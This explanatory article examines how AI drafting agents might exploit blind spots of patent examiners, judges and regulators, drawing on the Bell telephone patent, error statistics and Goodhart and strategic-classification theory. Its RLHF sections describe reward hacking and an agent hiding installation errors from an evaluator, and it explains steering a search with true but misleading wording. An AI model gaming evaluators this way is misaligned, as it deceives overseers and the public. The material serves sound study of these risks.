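# AI agents optimizing legal and regulatory filings against human adjudicators

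## What it means to optimize a filing against its adjudicator

Patent examiners, judges, auditors and regulators make many of their decisions by reading documents written by people who usually want a particular answer. An adjudicator is anyone whose job is to judge such a document. The document is a filing, such as a patent application, a legal brief, an annual report or a comment on a proposed rule. The filer is the party that submits it, together with any lawyer or software that drafts it. Optimizing a filing against its adjudicator means shaping it so that the adjudicator is more likely to approve it, whether or not the underlying case gets stronger. Lawyers have always done some of this. AI agents now draft filings too, and they can produce and compare versions far faster than a person. The newer concern is that they might learn to win by exploiting adjudicators' errors. Nobody has yet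 measured AI agents doing this with real adjudicators at scale.

The telephone patent is an early alleged example. Alexander Graham Bell applied for it on 14 February 1876 under the title *Improvement in Telegraphy*, and the Patent Office granted it three weeks later. Bell listed five advantages of his "undulatory" current, whose strength rises and falls gradually like a sound wave. All five concerned telegraphs, such as sending more signals on one wire and speeding up cable dispatches. He mentioned speech only briefly, late in the application. He described the human voice as one way of setting the apparatus in motion, and in the fifth and last of his claims he claimed rights over "transmitting vocal or other sounds telegraphically".

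In the 1880s the US government sued to cancel Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent. In the complaint, which appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Bell Telephone Co.* (1888), its lawyers alleged that Bell had "purposely framed his said application and claim in ambiguous and general terms". They argued that this wording led the examiner to take the invention for a mere improvement in telegraphy, so he did not look into the transmission of speech. If he had, they said, he might have found the work of Philipp Reis, a German scientist who had built and publicized a "Telephon" in the early 1860s. They argued that the office would have refused the patent without that wording.

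No court found this to be true. The Supreme Court decided only that the government could bring such a suit. The suit also had dubious origins, which *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) traces to the Pan-Electric Telephone Company, a would-be rival that had given shares to politicians and whose shareholders included the Attorney General. The government's own patent specialist said he believed the fraud charge but doubted he could prove it. Earlier in 1888, in a separate group of cases, the justices had upheld Bell's patent by four votes to three. They also rejected a fraud claim in those cases, but it concerned material that Bell had supposedly taken from his competitor Elisha Gray, not the title of the application. The government's suit lasted until November 1897, after the patent's seventeen-year term had expired, and ended "with neither winners nor losers", according to *The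 United States Government vs. Alexander Graham Bell* (Catania, 1999).

In *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* (2026), the patent scholar Dennis Crouch treats Bell's title as the ancestor of targeted drafting, the modern practice of wording an application so that it reaches a lenient group of examiners. It is doubtful that Bell intended this, for reasons given below. The mechanism the government described is still a real possibility, and it depends on how much an adjudicator gets to see.

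### Who reads a filing, and for how long

A patent application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and how to make and use it. The claims are numbered sentences that define what nobody else may make or sell without permission. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) classifies each application by the subject matter claimed, and an automated system then assigns it to an examiner. Examiners work in art units, groups that each handle one field of technology, so the way an applicant describes an invention affects who examines it.

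The examiner reads the claims and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, articles and other public information that might show the invention is old or obvious. The invention must also be of a kind that patents can cover, and the applicant must describe it clearly. The examiner sends the decision in a letter called an office action. If the decision is a notice of allowance, the applicant gets the patent. After a rejection, the applicant can argue or amend the claims, usually by narrowing them, and the examiner looks again. From the second examination onwards, the examiner may make a rejection final, and the applicant must then appeal, pay for more examination or give up. Lawyers call this exchange patent prosecution.

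An applicant whose case is still pending can also file a continuation, a further application with new claims on the invention already described. Continuations and closely related applications made up almost 24 percent of all applications in fiscal year 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent* (2025), an audit of how the office checks its examiners' work. After a refusal, an applicant can therefore try again, knowing some of the office's objections.

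The USPTO had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024, and that year it received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025) by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Patent Progress' summary of the same audit, *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025), reports that examiners have an average of 20 hours per application and that the search often takes up to half of that time. No opponent takes part in the examination, and the competitors who would lose most from a bad patent may not know about the application.

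In a court motion, by contrast, one party asks the judge for an order, such as dismissal of the other side's case, and files a brief setting out the facts and the law as it sees them. The other party files an opposition, and the first usually replies. The judge reads all of it, often with a law clerk who checks the cited cases and drafts a memorandum, and may hold a hearing. The judge has no fixed number of hours for the motion and fits it in among many other pending matters, but does not have to find every weakness alone, because the opponent has a motive to point them out. That protection is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer or does not respond, and it is absent in emergency applications that a judge hears from one side only.

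Two parties check a company's accounts. An outside auditor, whom the company pays, spends weeks or months testing the accounts against the underlying records. The auditor can ask for contracts and bank confirmations, but looks at samples and relies on managers for many explanations and estimates. The company then files its annual report with the securities regulator. In the United States, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission review each listed company's reports at least once every three years. They work mostly from the filing itself and send written questions, which the company answers. Investors and short sellers may object later, but during the review no adversary tells the auditor or the regulator which pages to examine more closely.

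Approval by a regulator can be far more thorough. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration its trial data, manufacturing details and proposed label. A team that includes physicians, statisticians and chemists then spends about ten months on a standard review. The agency can inspect factories, ask for more analyses and consult outside experts. Still, the company designed the trials and wrote the account of them, and no party has the job of arguing against approval. Rulemaking is more open, since anyone can comment on a proposed rule, including industries and campaigners with opposing aims, but the agency may struggle with the number of comments.

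### Blind spots and wrong decisions

In each of these settings, an interested party selects and arranges the facts the adjudicator sees, and the adjudicator has limited means of checking them or finding what was left out. As a result, adjudicators sometimes approve filings that do not meet the legal standard (false grants) and reject filings that do (false refusals). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which calls these missed rejections and incorrect rejections, described their effects in the patent system. After a false grant, competitors have to redesign their products or go to court, and consumers may face higher prices. After a false refusal, the applicant spends money on a response and may give up protection that the law would have allowed.

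False refusals are also more likely to be noticed than false grants, because a wrongly refused applicant knows about the refusal and has every reason to complain. A wrongly approved applicant has no such reason, so when no opponent is present the error can go uncorrected for years, which makes false grants safer for a filer looking for errors to benefit from.

Filers can plan around an adjudicator's errors only if those errors are predictable, which rules out the ones an examiner makes on an off day. A blind spot is a predictable condition under which an adjudicator errs, such as lack of time, a field that the adjudicator does not search, or an early number that pulls later estimates towards it (anchoring). Exploitation means using a blind spot to raise the chance of a favourable decision without improving the case on its merits. This definition depends on what the drafting does, not on the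 filer's state of mind, so it also covers software, which may choose a wording because similar wording succeeded before, without anyone planning to mislead.

### Advocacy, exploitation and lying

Suppose a company wants to patent a valve for hospital infusion pumps, the machines that drip drugs into a patient's vein. Its engineers don't know that dairies have used a very similar valve for decades.

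The person drafting the application could improve the case itself. A proper search would turn up the dairy valve, and the drafter could then narrow the claim to a spring arrangement that the dairies never had, so that the company asks only for what it deserves. The drafter could also present the invention clearly, by putting the spring in the opening paragraph, labelling it in the drawings and explaining what it does. This makes the merits easier to see without changing them.

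The drafter could also steer the examiner's search. Suppose the drafter has noticed that examiners of medical devices seldom look at food machinery. The drafter never looks there either, keeps the claim broad, and describes the valve in hospital language throughout, so that the examiner searches only among hospital equipment. Every sentence in the application is true. Finally, the drafter could lie, by inventing test results, or by finding the dairy valve and then declaring that nothing like it exists. Lying is at least plainly forbidden, since patent applicants owe the office a duty of candour and lawyers who mislead a court risk sanctions.

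Clear presentation and steering are much harder to separate, because the same words can do both. The valve is for infusion pumps, and leaving that out would make the examiner's work harder. Hospital equipment is also a sensible place to begin a search. Someone reading the finished application cannot tell whether the drafter chose the medical vocabulary to inform the examiner or to steer the search away from dairy equipment.

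Bell's application has the same ambiguity. As Beauchamp recounts, both Bell and Gray came to sound transmission while trying to make a telegraph carry more messages, so "Improvement in Telegraphy" may have been an honest description. In January 1879, just before the first telephone trial, Bell quarrelled with his own lawyer because he wanted to rest the case on his first four claims, about the current, while the lawyer cared only for the fifth, about vocal sounds. Bell's preference would be odd if he had deliberately hidden the telephone in the fifth claim. The government's lawyers also weakened their own account. In the complaint that the U.S. Supreme Court considered, they said that the examiner had warned Gray of an apparent conflict with Bell's application over transmitting vocal sounds, which suggests that the examiner had noticed the subject. They maintained that he still did not take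 Bell to be claiming speech.

Whatever Bell's motives, a federal judge in Boston read his patent broadly in 1881. The judge held that Bell had discovered "a new art", that of transmitting speech by electricity, and that the fifth claim covered telephones that worked quite differently from his. If the government was right about the examination, the application had avoided a search for earlier speech-transmitting inventions because it looked narrow, yet the patent later controlled a whole industry.

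Present-day examiners describe something comparable. They told the congressional auditors that many applicants open with claims "so broad they obscure the purported invention" and then send long, complicated amendments that examiners have even less time to read. Patent Progress, a site run by a technology trade association that wants stricter examination, presents this as applicants taking advantage of overstretched staff. Some surely are, but people also negotiate by asking for a lot and settling for less, and an applicant who does not yet know what the prior art contains has an ordinary reason to start with broad claims.

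One way to distinguish clear writing from steering is by its effect on weak applications. Clear writing should help an examiner approve good applications and see what is wrong with bad ones, while steering helps bad ones get approved. The difference shows up only across many filings, and only if somebody has an independent way of knowing which ones deserved approval, so the test is useless for a single application.

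### The adjudicator as an evaluator

AI researchers face a version of this problem when they train models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces many outputs, an evaluator scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator's scores only approximate what the developers want. If they score a coding model by whether its programs pass a set of tests, a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers gets the same score as one that does the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. It requires no malice in the model, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

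In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on people's approval. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This lets them train for qualities that no simple test can check, such as tact or a readable explanation, but people's mistakes also affect the score. If raters tend to prefer confident answers when they lack the time to check them, the main model is rewarded for confidence on the questions where checking matters most.

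An adjudicator resembles such an evaluator. A patent examiner, like the rater, judges a text with limited time and only partial access to the facts behind it, and returns a verdict far simpler than the reasons for it. An examiner who misses the dairy valve grants the same patent as one who searched everywhere and found nothing. An AI system that learned only from grants and refusals could not tell those two grants apart, and would treat whatever preceded either one as worth repeating.

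Adjudicators differ from training evaluators most obviously in speed. A training evaluator can score an answer in seconds, while the average wait for a first office action on a patent application was 20.5 months in January 2025, according to the USPTO. No agent could learn much by filing, waiting and trying again. It would need to learn from past decisions or from a simulated adjudicator, a model built to predict how the real one would decide.

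A filer who deceives an adjudicator can also face legal penalties, which have no counterpart in ordinary training. Reputation matters too, since a law firm that misleads a judge will probably appear before that judge again. A company that files only once, or a drafting service whose name never appears on the document, has less to lose. Official approvals can also be undone. A higher court may reverse a judge, a regulator may withdraw a drug, and the Supreme Court's ruling in the Bell litigation confirmed that the government can ask a court to cancel a patent obtained by fraud.

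Opponents are probably the most important difference, but it matters a great deal when they appear. In a contested motion, they answer before the judge rules. In patent examination, they usually appear after the grant, when the owner already holds the right and they have to pay to challenge it. The Patent Office approved Bell's telephone application in three weeks. Lawyers for Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic who said he had built telephones first, later spent three and a half years collecting 8,000 pages of testimony against the patent and lost by one vote.

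## Theory: why a fallible adjudicator rewards error as well as merit

Exploitation can get into an AI-drafted filing by request, by selection or by training. Request is the familiar route, as when the company with the infusion-pump valve tells its drafting agent to word the application so that the examiner won't look at food machinery. Somebody intended the exploitation in that case, and the instruction may survive as evidence.

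Selection can reward an adjudicator's errors without anyone intending it. Suppose a patent firm tries several drafting tools and keeps the one whose applications succeed most often. That tool happens to describe every invention in the vocabulary of a single industry, so examiners search more narrowly and grant more. The firm renews its subscription without learning why the tool does well, and the tool never changes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study the same effect in *Whether or Where?*, which looks at AI systems that generate many answers and return the highest-scoring one. Picking from more candidates can make the chosen answers worse, even without retraining.

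Training changes the model itself. A developer rewards it for drafts that a simulated adjudicator approves, much as researchers have done with simulated regulations, or trains it on past filings and their outcomes. Either way, the model can learn wording that worked because of an adjudicator's blind spot, and then use it for every client. Only exploitation by request requires anyone to intend it, so rules against deliberate deception may entirely miss exploitation that arises from selection or training.

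### How errors add up across many filings

A hypothetical patent office receives 1,000 applications, of which 600 are sound, meaning that they meet the legal standard, and 400 are unsound. Its examiners pass 95 percent of the sound applications and 20 percent of the unsound ones. (These figures are invented, and real examiners' error rates are harder to measure.) The office grants 570 + 80 = 650 patents, of which 80, or 12.3 percent, are false grants. The table shows how these numbers change if drafters become better at getting unsound applications past examiners, file more of them, or both.

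| Situation | Sound grants | False grants | False share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 570 | 80 | 12.3% |
| Examiners pass 40% of unsound applications | 570 | 160 | 21.9% |
| Applicants file twice as many unsound applications | 570 | 160 | 21.9% |
| Both changes together | 570 | 320 | 36.0% |

Doubling the number of unsound applications produces as many bad patents as doubling their chance of success. Cheap drafting could therefore greatly increase the number of bad patents even if no AI system learned about examiners. The office might not notice, because its grant rate barely changes. With both changes, it grants 890 of 1,400 applications, or 63.6 percent, slightly less than the initial 65 percent, while the share of granted patents that are unsound nearly triples.

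The arithmetic assumes that examiners' error rates don't change as the number of applications grows. If the office doesn't hire more examiners, each one has less time per application, and both kinds of error probably become more common.

Applicants can also try again. If an unsound application has a 20 percent chance of success on each try, it has a 48.8 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. Suppose every refused applicant in the original example tries up to three times. Nearly all of the 30 sound applications that the examiners wrongly refused are now granted, but false grants rise from 80 to about 195, or 24.5 percent of all grants.

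In practice, repeated tries are rarely independent. An examiner who has found the dairy valve once will remember it, and if four fifths of unsound applications would fail before any examiner, refiling them achieves nothing. But an applicant who reads the objections and redrafts around them may succeed more often than if the tries were independent.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Drafting software lets filers do much of this trial and error before they submit anything to the office. In the simplest model, an adjudicator gives each draft a score equal to its merit plus an exploitable error, the amount by which the adjudicator's blind spots raise that draft's score. The filer produces *n* drafts, predicts their scores and submits the one with the highest predicted score. Merit can differ between drafts of the same case because the filer may ask for different things in each. A draft that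 claims only the valve's new spring arrangement has more merit than one that claims the whole valve.

Suppose that merit and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with an average of zero. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models optimized against an imperfect score, then gives the expected merit of a draft with a given score:

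expected merit = score × variance of merit ÷ (variance of merit + variance of error)

When merit and error have equal variances, each accounts for half of any expected gain in score. If both variances are 1, the best of ten drafts is expected to score 2.18 points above an average draft, with 1.09 points from merit and 1.09 from error. The expected gain rises to 3.55 points for the best of 100 drafts and 4.58 for the best of 1,000, so each extra draft adds less, but the split stays the same.

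Half of the chosen draft's gain in score is merit, so it is better than an average draft, but it can still pass without meeting the legal standard. Suppose the law requires 2 points of merit, and the examiner approves any draft that scores at least 2. A single draft passes about 8 percent of the time. The highest-scoring of ten passes about 56 percent of the time, although its merit is on average nearly a point below what the law requires.

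The share of the gain that is merit depends more on the variances of merit and error than on the number of drafts. If the variance of error is four times that of merit, only a fifth of the gain is merit. If all the drafts make the same claims and differ only in wording, merit hardly varies and almost all the gain is error. Some of that error may be harmless, since a flattering draft can save a sound application that the examiner would otherwise have underrated. Still, a tool that searches among phrasings is more worrying than one that searches among narrower and broader claims.

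The model also assumes that the filer can predict the adjudicator's score exactly. But a simulated adjudicator makes its own mistakes, so the filer will partly select drafts that only the simulator overrates. If these mistakes vary as much as merit and error each do, choosing the best of ten drafts raises the real score by 1.78 points instead of 2.18. Better simulators would therefore help filers find both drafts with more merit and drafts that the real adjudicator overrates.

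The least realistic assumption is that error and merit are independent. The breadth and vagueness that should get a claim rejected may also make it easier to get past an examiner. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) covers cases in which error and merit are related. If both are normally distributed, error has twice the standard deviation of merit, and their correlation is −0.6, then merit falls by about 0.08 points on average for each extra point of score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "strong Goodhart" for this situation, in which further optimization makes the outcome worse. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

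### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions almost never produce extreme values, but heavy-tailed distributions produce them often enough that when the sum of two quantities is huge, usually only one of them is extreme. Adjudicators' errors could plausibly be heavy-tailed. Most changes to the wording of a patent application make no difference, but one might send it to an art unit that never searches the relevant field.

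*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that error is independent of merit and proves what happens to the average merit of cases scoring above a cutoff as the cutoff rises without limit. If error has a heavy tail and merit a sufficiently lighter one, that average falls back to the average for all cases, because an enormous score is then evidence of an enormous error. If error has a very light tail, as a normal distribution does, and merit has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

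Gui and colleagues studied some of the intermediate cases. With Laplace errors, whose tails are thicker than those of normal errors but still thin out exponentially, merit rises and then levels off. They also found that selection can do worse than choosing at random, even with normal errors, if the weakest candidates have the most erratic scores, because the top scores then belong mostly to weak candidates that got lucky. This might describe an office that decides clear applications predictably and muddled ones erratically.

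Heavy tails also make it more rewarding to produce drafts in bulk. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) considers gains that follow a Pareto distribution, in which most tweaks achieve little and a few achieve a lot. The typical best gain from *K* drafts grows roughly as *K* to the power 1/α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α at 3, going from 10 drafts to 1,000 multiplies the best gain by about 4.6. With normally distributed errors, it only doubles.

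Nobody seems to have measured the tails of adjudicators' errors, but the evidence from AI scoring models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two such models were mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested learned scoring models on public sets of answers in several subjects and found few cases where picking from more candidates hurt, all in coding. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of score distributions, picking the best of *n* avoids the severe failures that can occur in RLHF. This suggests that selection may be less dangerous than training.

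These averages could still mislead an institution that audits itself. Gui and colleagues point out that when a system picks the best of 64 candidates, about half of its choices come from the top 1 percent of scores. An office that checks a random sample of ordinary filings would learn little about how its examiners handle drafts from that top 1 percent.

### Suspicion as a remedy

An adjudicator who knew all this could compensate by moving each score towards the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that some correction is necessary because, even when estimates are right on average, the one picked for being highest tends to be too high. In the equal-variance example, the adjudicator should halve every score's distance from the average. The size of the correction depends on how much of the variation is error, which an examiner facing unfamiliar drafting software doesn't know.

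Cruder suspicion can hurt honest filers. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a reviewer who knows that a better-informed proposer chose one proposal from several. In its main example, the proposer has eight options and the reviewer has a 25 percent chance of being able to judge the one submitted. If the reviewer accepted every proposal they couldn't judge, the proposer would too often choose one that benefited only the proposer. If the reviewer rejected them all, only proposals good for both sides could pass, so the proposer would submit only those and the reviewer would be wrong to reject them. The reviewer therefore accepts some of the proposals they can't judge and rejects the rest. About 84 percent of proposals are good for both sides, but the reviewer accepts only 34 percent overall.

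This problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Nearly every proposal becomes good for both sides, yet the acceptance rate falls towards 25 percent, the share of cases in which the reviewer can judge for herself. If the same logic held for filings, adjudicators would wrongly refuse some filings merely because they knew that software can produce a thousand drafts.

The model lets the reviewer refuse out of mistrust, but a patent examiner has to give legal reasons, and suspecting that a filing was picked from a thousand drafts is not a legal reason. A regulator with wide discretion is closer to the model than an examiner or a judge.

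### Rules that allow for gaming

An institution could choose a rule that still works after people adapt to it, instead of mistrusting individual filings. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change their features at a cost. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

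The Jury can respond by raising its threshold, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a place at the school is worth $2,000 to every family and a book costs $10, so a family will buy up to 200 books to get in. If the school wants homes that started with at least 100 books, it should demand 300, because only those families will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. The school then admits exactly the right children, but many deserving families have bought books they had no use for.

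Hardt and colleagues proved that a similar approach is close to optimal whenever the difficulty of gaming has a simple form, in which each possible set of features has its own level of difficulty. They also tested it on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the difficulty for spammers was wrong. When the difficulty has a more complicated form, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding rules that merely can't be improved by small adjustments. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a dependable alternative, because outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. Patent offices and courts publish many of their decisions.

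The approach depends on the Jury knowing what gaming costs. If books fall to $5, a family can buy 400, so every home in town meets the threshold of 300 and the rule no longer distinguishes between them. AI drafting could similarly undermine any standard that institutions have based, deliberately or not, on the price of a lawyer's time. Unlike the model's Jury, real adjudicators don't apply one published formula. The model also assumes that changing a filing affects only its appearance, when it can also improve the case.

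Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, give the institution more freedom by letting it choose any test, including one that approves some cases at random. An agent who always wants approval can secretly make a case look better than it is, and bigger exaggerations cost more. Their term for this, falsification, covers teaching to the test as well as the cheating devices that carmakers used in emissions tests. If falsification is free, no test conveys any information, and the institution might as well approve everything or nothing.

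If falsification is costly, the best test has a bar above the true standard, which deserving agents reach by exaggerating. It may also have to approve some undeserving cases at random so that those agents don't exaggerate too. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the best test approves every deserving case and no others when making a barely adequate case look perfect costs a third more than approval is worth. When that costs only two thirds of what approval is worth, the best test approves 80 percent of deserving cases and about 13 percent of those that fall barely short.

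A test is falsification-proof if it leaves agents no reason to exaggerate. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that such tests spare honest people the expense of exaggerating and level the playing field. Yet Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best test is generally not falsification-proof when the institution can't see the falsification. A falsification-proof test is best in a simpler version of the model with only two kinds of case, good and bad. If the institution in that version can also detect how much the agent falsifies, a test with many grades preserves at least half the value of full information, even when falsification costs nothing. Any exaggeration makes the marginal grades less believable, so the agent loses approvals that honesty would have won.

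No patent office could lawfully approve a fixed share of applications it knew to be bad. The theory also assumes that the institution can commit to its test in advance. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) drops that assumption and lets a principal test the same agent repeatedly. The need to deter manipulation then limits how intensively she can test, so she either decides correctly after a delay that lowers her payoff or decides at once and risks a mistake.

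### Random inspection

An institution can also check some claims at random. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the game that Hardt and colleagues described. Gaming stops when the chance of detection, multiplied by what the gamer loses if caught, is at least as large as the saving from gaming.

In one example, an applicant's payoff is 1 if accepted and −1 if caught faking, so detection lowers it by 2. Earning a genuine credential reduces the payoff by 0.6, while faking a statement of assets reduces it by 0.2, so an undetected fake leaves the applicant 0.4 better off. The applicant therefore fakes if inspectors catch less than 20 percent of fakes, since the expected loss from detection is then below 0.4. The expected loss is 0.1 at a 5 percent detection rate, so the applicant fakes, but it rises to 0.8 at 40 percent, where the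 applicant earns the credential instead.

Inspectors sometimes accuse honest people, so more inspection isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society does best with just enough inspection to deter gaming. When people differ in how much they fear being caught, the institution may do best to tolerate some gaming, because deterring those who fear it least would take too much inspection.

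Penalties are a weaker deterrent when a filing contains no lie. An inspector who reads the valve application carefully finds only true sentences about hospital equipment. If she searches more widely and refuses the patent, the applicant loses only the approval. In the example above, that smaller loss would raise the tipping point from 20 to 40 percent. If refiling is easy enough that the applicant loses only 0.3 from a refusal, even certain detection does not outweigh a saving of 0.4.

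### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Inspection matters because adjudicators don't see everything a filer did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem in a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) where the AI system knows everything that happens but the human evaluator sees only some of it. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. Training therefore favours behaviour that looks good to the evaluator, whether or not it is good.

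In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. If an installation fails, the agent can let the error message appear or add a command that hides it. When the log shows no error, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted that installation. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, it rates a log with no error above one that shows the error, and training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, as the evaluator became more suspicious, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

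The general result holds because the difference between how good behaviour looks and how good it is equals the evaluator's overestimation minus their underestimation. If the truly best behaviour and the best-looking behaviour each fall short by the other's standard, moving from the first to the second raises apparent value and lowers true value. The difference therefore grows, which can happen only if the evaluator overestimates more, underestimates less, or both.

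Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, and here it reduces real value even though it sounds like an improvement. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan next steps. In a filing, inflation would be wording that hides the dairy valve. Overjustification would be pages of test results that reassure the examiner at the client's expense without strengthening the claim.

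The proof assumes one evaluator with fixed values, unlimited comparisons, and observations without random noise. It describes behaviour perfectly optimized for the evaluator's approval, which real training only approaches, and it doesn't establish how large the harm will be. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Modelling the evaluator's limited view during training can also help. In four small test settings, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three.

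Most of these assumptions don't hold at a patent office, which has thousands of examiners who disagree with one another and issues its decisions slowly, one at a time. This would make the training signal noisier, but an examiner still couldn't tell that the drafter had chosen not to run a search.

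## How often patent examiners err, and when

Nobody has a list of the patent applications that deserve a patent, so every estimate of examiners' errors compares their decisions with someone else's. The USPTO has a second reader check a sample of its examiners' work. Courts reconsider the few patents that someone challenges, and researchers compare examiners with one another or with foreign patent offices. These comparisons give very different error rates, partly because they count different things.

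### The patent office's own figures

The USPTO's Office of Patent Quality Assurance (OPQA) reviews about 12,000 office actions a year, roughly 1 percent of the total, chosen at random from those examiners send out each week. Reviewers check four main legal requirements: eligible subject matter, novelty, non-obviousness and a clear description. In fiscal year 2023, compliance with each requirement ranged from 92 to 98 percent, according to GAO, but only 84 percent of the office actions complied with all four. The overall rate is lower because an office action that fails one requirement can still meet the other three. The USPTO reports the separate rates to Congress and sets goals for them, but has no goal for the overall rate.

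GAO describes the 84 percent as a share of patents, but the sample consists of office actions, including rejections. The other 16 percent therefore includes both wrongful rejections and failures to reject, and an examiner can still correct some of these errors before the case ends.

OPQA may also miss errors, because its managers rarely recheck a verdict that an office action was correct. GAO found that managers changed 41 verdicts between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024, 39 of them from an error to a pass. Those changes are too few to matter among more than 40,000 reviews, but the verdicts that nobody rechecked are a bigger concern. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that eight of OPQA's 62 reviewers had reported unusually few errors in at least two of three years. One of them found obviousness errors in 3 of 231 office actions, when the average rate would have produced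 about 25. OPQA's procedures called for audits of such reviewers, but its formula could not select anyone because it required a reviewer to have found a negative number of errors.

Supervisors grade individual examiners separately, and GAO concluded that these grades probably overstate quality. A supervisor must review at least eight of the roughly 140 office actions an examiner issues each year, but doesn't have to choose them at random. One examiner told the auditors that examiners could pick which of their own actions were reviewed. Supervisors can also leave an error out of the score and deal with it through coaching. The error rate is the number of errors divided by all the office actions the examiner issued, including those nobody reviewed. An examiner with errors in all eight reviewed actions would get an error rate of 5.7 percent (8 ÷ 140) and pass, because the limit is 6.49 percent.

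Even when OPQA finds an error, the examiner's supervisor may not correct it. The inspector general audited 2,938 office actions from fiscal years 2021 to 2023 in which OPQA had already found a mistake, all in continuing applications (continuations and their close relatives). In a statistical sample of 65 with roughly the same mix of error types, supervisors had left 23 uncorrected. That projects to about 1,040 of the 2,938, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 752 to 1,328. The 23 office actions contained 15 wrongful rejections and 10 missed rejections that ended in a patent. Managers said that applicants had already resolved some of the errors by amending or cancelling claims. Because the audit covered only office actions with known mistakes, it doesn't show how often examiners err.

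OPQA's random reviews found an error rate of about 17 percent for continuing applications. The rate rises to about 25 percent when the count includes double patenting, in which an applicant gets a second patent on much the same invention. The USPTO leaves double patenting errors out of its annual reports. OPQA also checked approvals in unusually large families of related applications and found errors in almost 39 percent. It chose those cases deliberately, so the figure doesn't describe patents in general, but it suggests that examiners err more when they have many related applications to compare.

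An internal reviewer can also share the examiner's blind spots. If neither thinks to search dairy equipment, the infusion-pump valve patent counts as correctly granted.

### Are 40 percent of patents invalid?

People fighting a patent in court can pay for a much longer search than an examiner has time for, and their results make the office look much worse. About 40 percent of patents challenged in federal court are found invalid, according to a 2015 study by John Allison, Mark Lemley and David Schwartz that GAO cites. At the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal that reconsiders granted patents, about a third of the patents in cases that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of the claims at issue.

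Fewer than 1 percent of patents are ever challenged at the board, though critics often use such figures as evidence about patents in general. At most ten of every 1,000 patents reach the board, and if a third of those lose claims, it has found about three bad patents and left at least 990 untested. The USPTO argues that the challenged patents are weaker than average, because companies accused of infringement often pay for a licence to a strong patent and fight a weak one. Some selection probably runs the other way too, since there is little reason to spend money attacking a commercially worthless patent, even if it is invalid. Courts also change their reading of the law, so a patent they strike down may have met the standard when the examiner approved it.

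The challenges are better evidence of why examiners err than of how often they do. A USPTO study of patents that the board had overturned found that in most cases the examiner had never seen the prior art the challenger used. Examiners probably didn't know the emerging technology or its terminology well enough to find it.

*Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared decisions on the same inventions at the US, European, Japanese, Korean and Chinese patent offices. It separated each office's general strictness from its lapses, and counted a grant as a mistake if it fell below that office's own standard. By this measure, fewer than 10 percent of each office's grants were mistakes. In another version of the study, de Rassenfosse and colleagues put the range at 2 to 6 percent, with higher rates in software and biotechnology than in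 mechanical engineering. They attributed the gap between their results and the court figures to litigated patents being unusual.

This is good evidence against applying the 40 percent figure to all patents. However, the method cannot detect an error that an office makes consistently. If US examiners always overlooked the same kind of prior art, the office would appear to be applying a low standard consistently. The study therefore tends to miss the most predictable errors, which are also the most useful to a filer.

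Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, studied 55 million decisions on 20 million individual claims from 2010 to 2015. They measured how similar each claim's text was to that of earlier claims, and used a model of the bargaining between applicant and examiner to estimate how different a claim had to be to deserve approval. About 80 percent of claims start out too close to earlier ones. After examination, about 7 percent of granted claims are still too close, and nearly one patent in five contains at least one of them. The text measure might miss an old device described in new words, so the true rate could be higher.

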